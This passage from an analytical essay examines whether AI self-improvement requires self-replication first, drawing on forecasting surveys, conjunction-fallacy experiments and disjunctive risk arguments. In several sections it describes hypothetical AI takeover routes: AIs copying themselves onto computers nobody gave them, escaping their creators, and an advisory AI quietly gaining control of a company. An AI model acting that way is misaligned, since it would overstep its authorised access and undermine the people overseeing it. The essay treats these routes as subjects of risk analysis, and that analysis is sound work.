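Only the first row represents the claim that self-improvement requires replication. Even in that row, a forecast that both will happen by 2030 doesn't give a date for each, so it doesn't show which one the forecaster expects first.

The skeptics' medians are in the opposite order, with 2 per cent for AI writing AI and 1 per cent for replication. A person who gave both numbers could not consistently believe that replication is necessary for AI to write AI, because a necessary condition can't be less likely than what depends on it. This is only weak evidence against the chain, because the two medians may come from different people and the replication question required much more than making a working copy.

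Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts about combinations of events, though they suspect that the events are connected and list the strength of those connections as a subject for further research. The answers also varied with the time people spent on them. Concerned participants gave a median of 25 per cent when they spent about an hour on the replication question, but 40 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on a nearly identical one. That difference is as large as the gap between their figures for replication and for AI writing AI. The wording was also unclear to one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, who asked on LessWrong whether the replication question required only that surviving copies start new ones, or that the AI break into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder.

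At a deeper level, the two groups disagreed about arguments with many steps, such as the three-stage one. The concerned group gave these arguments more weight, while the skeptics doubted that they were much use for predicting the future. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, which makes their arguments long. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both comments can be true, but neither helps to decide whether a particular step, such as the one from self-replication to self-improvement, is sound.

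A good forecasting record on other subjects is of limited help in judging forecasts about AI. The skeptics and the concerned participants took part in a follow-up to a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters had also failed to persuade each other. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a check in September 2025 found that both groups had greatly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. Forecasters who expect every capability too late could still correctly predict the order in which capabilities arrive, but nobody has tested whether they do.

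More recent forecasts are mostly about AI research. METR (2025) introduced a further forecasting study by noting that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and that people still disagree about what the measurements imply. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, by akiranin, quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. Clark's forecast is about a system that could build its own successor, and it is not conditional on that system first copying itself onto other people's computers.

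Clark also works at a company that is trying to automate its research, which gives him better information than most people have and a stake in the answer. In interviews for the blog The Attack Surface, researchers said that leaders of AI companies regularly discuss recursive self-improvement, while academics discuss it less and are more sceptical. One explanation they gave was that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. The results of a survey of company staff would therefore partly reflect who had chosen to work there.

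CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to illustrate a further limit of probability estimates. Suppose one side has a star, two are blank, and you have not seen the other three. You know the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six. A single probability would hide the difference between what you know and what you can't rule out. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from this kind of ignorance, not from randomness. Conitzer similarly thinks researchers lack even a clear framework for considering the likely outcomes of self-improvement.

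Expert judgement can show which capabilities informed people worry about, what evidence would change their minds, and whether they think the capabilities have an obvious order. To test the order itself, researchers would have to ask forecasters which capability will come first, using thresholds fixed in advance. They would also have to ask how likely AI is to automate its own research if developers prevent it from copying itself, since a forecaster who thought self-replication was a necessary step would have to answer zero.

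## Why the argument persuades and is repeated

People often find a prediction more believable when it has several connected steps, but adding a step can't make it more likely to come true, because every step has to happen. This may be partly why the three-stage argument convinces people, even though its step from self-replication to self-improvement has little support.

### One route and several routes

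Suppose there is a probability of 0.6 that developers build a generally intelligent AI. If they do, the probability that it copies itself is 0.5, and if it does that too, the probability that it goes on to improve itself is 0.4. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the third stage always ends in disaster. The probability of the whole chain is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Now add two other routes to disaster, each with a probability of 0.1 and each independent of the chain and of the other. People avoid disaster only if all three routes fail, so the probability of at least one disaster is:

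1 − (0.88 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.29

The two extra routes more than double the total risk without making the chain any more likely. The total depends on how much the routes overlap, ranging from 0.12 if the extra routes could happen only when the chain did to 0.32 if no two routes could happen together. Real routes probably overlap somewhat, because a careless developer would make several of them more likely at once.

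The chain's probability also changes if self-replication is optional. If an AI is equally likely to improve itself whether or not it has copied itself, the probability of general intelligence followed by self-improvement is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, twice the probability when self-replication is required.

Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, answers critics who say that the case for AI risk depends on a long series of events. He describes four ways in which AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity:

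- **Hardware overhang:** computers become very powerful before anyone knows how to use them for general intelligence, and a new algorithm then makes it possible to run thousands or millions of AIs at once.
- **Speed explosion:** AIs design faster computers, which let them think faster and design the next computers sooner.
- **Intelligence explosion:** AIs design more intelligent AIs, which do the same.
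- **Gradual shift:** companies and governments hand over more and more work, until AI runs large parts of society.

Any one of these could be enough, and they could also combine. Two involve self-improvement, but none requires an AI to copy itself onto computers that nobody gave it.

In a later piece, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) adds that an AI would be dangerous even if it was good only at what major damage requires, such as hacking, biological warfare or manipulating people. It might not have to escape, because its creators could release it for profit or out of conviction. In one of his scenarios, an AI officially only gives a company advice. The advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by rejecting it, and the AI is in control without leaving its computer.

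*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the usual argument in order to list its gaps. In that outline, superhuman AI could take control quickly, perhaps through self-improvement, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also don't rely on the third stage in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, explains that they consider rapid recursive self-improvement fairly likely but not necessary to their argument. In its place, they need only the premise that AIs will keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Their conclusion is more extreme than the three-stage argument's, but it depends on fewer stages. It still needs a reason to think that such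 AIs would act against people.

### Splitting an event into too many stages

Multiplying probabilities can also make an event look too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance of clearing each, or about 2 per cent overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. On Silver's figures, he had a 25 per cent chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 per cent. He later won the nomination.

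Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make with this method. First, they don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough to account for success at earlier ones. For example, an AI that has already moved its weights to a rented computer is probably good enough at such work to start a copy there. Second, they overlook other ways the outcome could happen. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

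The third mistake is easy to make with the three-stage argument. Suppose someone splits self-replication, the second stage, into finding a computer, moving the weights, starting the copy and keeping it running, and gives each step a probability of 0.7. The probability of self-replication falls from 0.5 to 0.24, and the probability of the whole chain falls from 0.12 to about 0.06, although nothing about AI has changed.

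Some people dispute that this is a fallacy. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had already made each probability conditional on success at earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a reasoning trap. One commenter recalled that the best forecasters in a forecasting project had used the method all the time. The multiplication is correct, but the result is only as accurate as the conditional probabilities and the list of routes.

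Counting separate routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating the probability of each of many routes produces a large overestimate of the total. For example, ten independent routes with a probability of 2 per cent each give a total risk of 18 per cent. If someone overestimates each at 5 per cent, which may not feel very different, the total rises to 40 per cent.

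### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied how people intuitively judge the probability of combined events. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. They called this error the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to people judging how well each description fitted Linda.

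Other experiments in the same study are closer to the three-stage argument because they involve events that cause one another. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same suspension would occur. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, so the forecasters rated the detailed scenario more than three times as likely as one of its parts.

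The same thing happened with oil, though the difference was smaller. The average estimated probability was 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

A further experiment suggests that the causal link matters. When students compared "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" with a statement that added that he was over 55, 58 per cent wrongly called the second more probable. Only 29 per cent made the mistake when the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G., whose age doesn't help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

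Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first judgement raises the second. In the invented example, an AI that has copied itself has a 0.4 probability of improving itself. A reader who takes 0.4 as the probability of all three stages gets a figure more than three times too high.

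They also warn that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. If this is right, people will tend to overrate the single route through general intelligence, self-replication and self-improvement, and underrate less striking routes that together carry the same risk.

### How well the finding has held up

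One objection is that people who see "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" might take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this misreading can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one of the two statements.

A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters had not considered an invasion of Poland until they read the scenario, and then reasonably raised their estimate of a diplomatic break. The two groups' answers would still be inconsistent, but more because the first group overlooked a possibility than because the second group reasoned badly. Likewise, someone who hears the three-stage argument for the first time may have good reason to think disaster more likely than before. It would still be a mistake to think the three-stage route more likely than disaster by any route.

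How the question presents the numbers also makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about heart attacks in a health survey in several ways, and counted how many gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one:

| Form of the question | Students who made the mistake |
|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 31% |
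| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that counting people instead of stating probabilities removes the effect, and that any effect that remains comes from the word "and", since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean people who are both or the two groups put together. Kahneman disagreed, so they designed experiments together, with a colleague, Barbara Mellers, as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description.

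In the first experiment, which also included an unrelated occupation, the effect appeared with both "and" and Hertwig's clearer wording, "and are", but a similar problem about a man called James produced no effect. In the second, which had no unrelated items, the effect appeared only with "and", as Hertwig had expected. In the third, participants ranked the description among five others before estimating, and the effect appeared with both wordings, as Kahneman had expected. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant.

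Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people and registered their plan in advance. On average, participants thought that about 10 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, but 19 were "bank tellers and feminists". The clearer wording gave almost the same result, so the ambiguity of "and" did not explain the difference. The problem about James again produced no effect.

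The conjunction fallacy is therefore real but depends on the material. Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to bring it out and said that their results could not show how common it is in everyday life. None of these experiments was about AI. Researchers could test the three-stage argument by asking one group how likely it is that people lose control of AI by 2050, and another how likely it is that this happens through general intelligence, self-replication and self-improvement in turn. If the second group gave the higher figure, people would be finding the scenario more credible because of details that can't make it more likely.

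Giving a probability for every route may have the opposite effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes research in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it, and examines whether people simply misunderstand the numbers. The unlikelihood effect would tend to favour a story told without figures, which is how most people hear the three-stage argument.

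### Other reasons people might repeat it

Some evidence suggests that stories and arguments about AI change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Afterwards, the median estimated probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and Soares has an interest in the result. But if newcomers are easier to convince, an argument could spread widely without persuading many specialists.

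Vividness seems to help too. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, which reports a study led by Tabi Ward, recommends using vivid stories to raise concern, ideally with an identifiable victim. The stories in the study were about risks such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, so the study supports telling stories but not the three-stage story in particular.

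A sequence may also make a message easier to follow. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moving to emerging ones, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophe. These three steps are ordered by when people face the problems, not by one causing the next. Focus groups are also too small to show how the wider public would react.

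Other evidence suggests that the three-stage argument is a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that nearer harms, such as unemployment and damage to mental health, raise concern more effectively than extinction does. They say one obstacle is that people underestimate exponential growth, which the third stage depends on.

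The remaining explanations are conjecture, though some are plausible. The argument may seem natural because it resembles a familiar account of life, in which organisms reproduce and their descendants become more capable. Writers on AI do use such comparisons. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI progress with the growth of the human brain since our ancestors resembled chimpanzees, and with bacteria that double every hour and seem to fill a dish suddenly. But this doesn't show that the comparisons are what persuades readers.

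Fiction about machines that escape their makers could make the argument easier to imagine. There is good evidence that ease of recall affects judgement in general. Tversky and Kahneman asked some people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and others how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. It is a guess that films and novels affect beliefs about AI in this way, and they could also make people less willing to believe the argument. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that people often dismiss AI risk because parts of it remind them of science fiction. The essay therefore leaves self-improvement and advanced nanotechnology out of its scenarios and argues that an AI with superior speed, memory and planning would still be dangerous.

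People who write rules need warning signs they can name and test, which may be why self-replication and self-improvement appear so often in statements and company policies. A reader who sees the two listed together could easily assume that they happen in order, even though the best-known statements join them with "or".

News coverage could have a similar effect by presenting each new capability as a step towards the next. The Fudan tests of self-replication came out before Anthropic's essay drew wide attention to self-improvement, so someone who learned about AI from headlines might conclude that the capabilities arrived in that order. Journalists altered Hawking's remark when they summarised it, but one example doesn't show that news coverage made the argument popular.

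### What the simple version gains and loses

The three-stage argument gives people a warning they can remember and repeat. It also names capabilities that researchers can test, such as whether an AI can get a working copy of itself running on another machine. A vague property like being "too powerful" is much harder to test. Talking about catastrophe also doesn't seem to make people forget present harms, despite the common objection that it does. Huber, reporting for the University of Zurich on a study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, writes that people stayed aware of current threats even after reading about apocalyptic ones.

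The harm comes from treating the three capabilities as a timetable. A regulator who waited for AI to replicate before looking for self-improvement would have had no reason to examine the research Claude was already leading at Anthropic. Sotala warns that focusing on any single scenario makes people more likely to miss the others. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody knows where the important thresholds are, so people who wait for a clear sign may have little time left to act.

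A very specific story is also easy to criticise. Sotala accepts that critics are right to object when a scenario contains many unnecessary details. But showing that self-improvement doesn't need self-replication refutes only one route to disaster. In the invented example, the two separate routes alone would still leave a 19 per cent chance of disaster.
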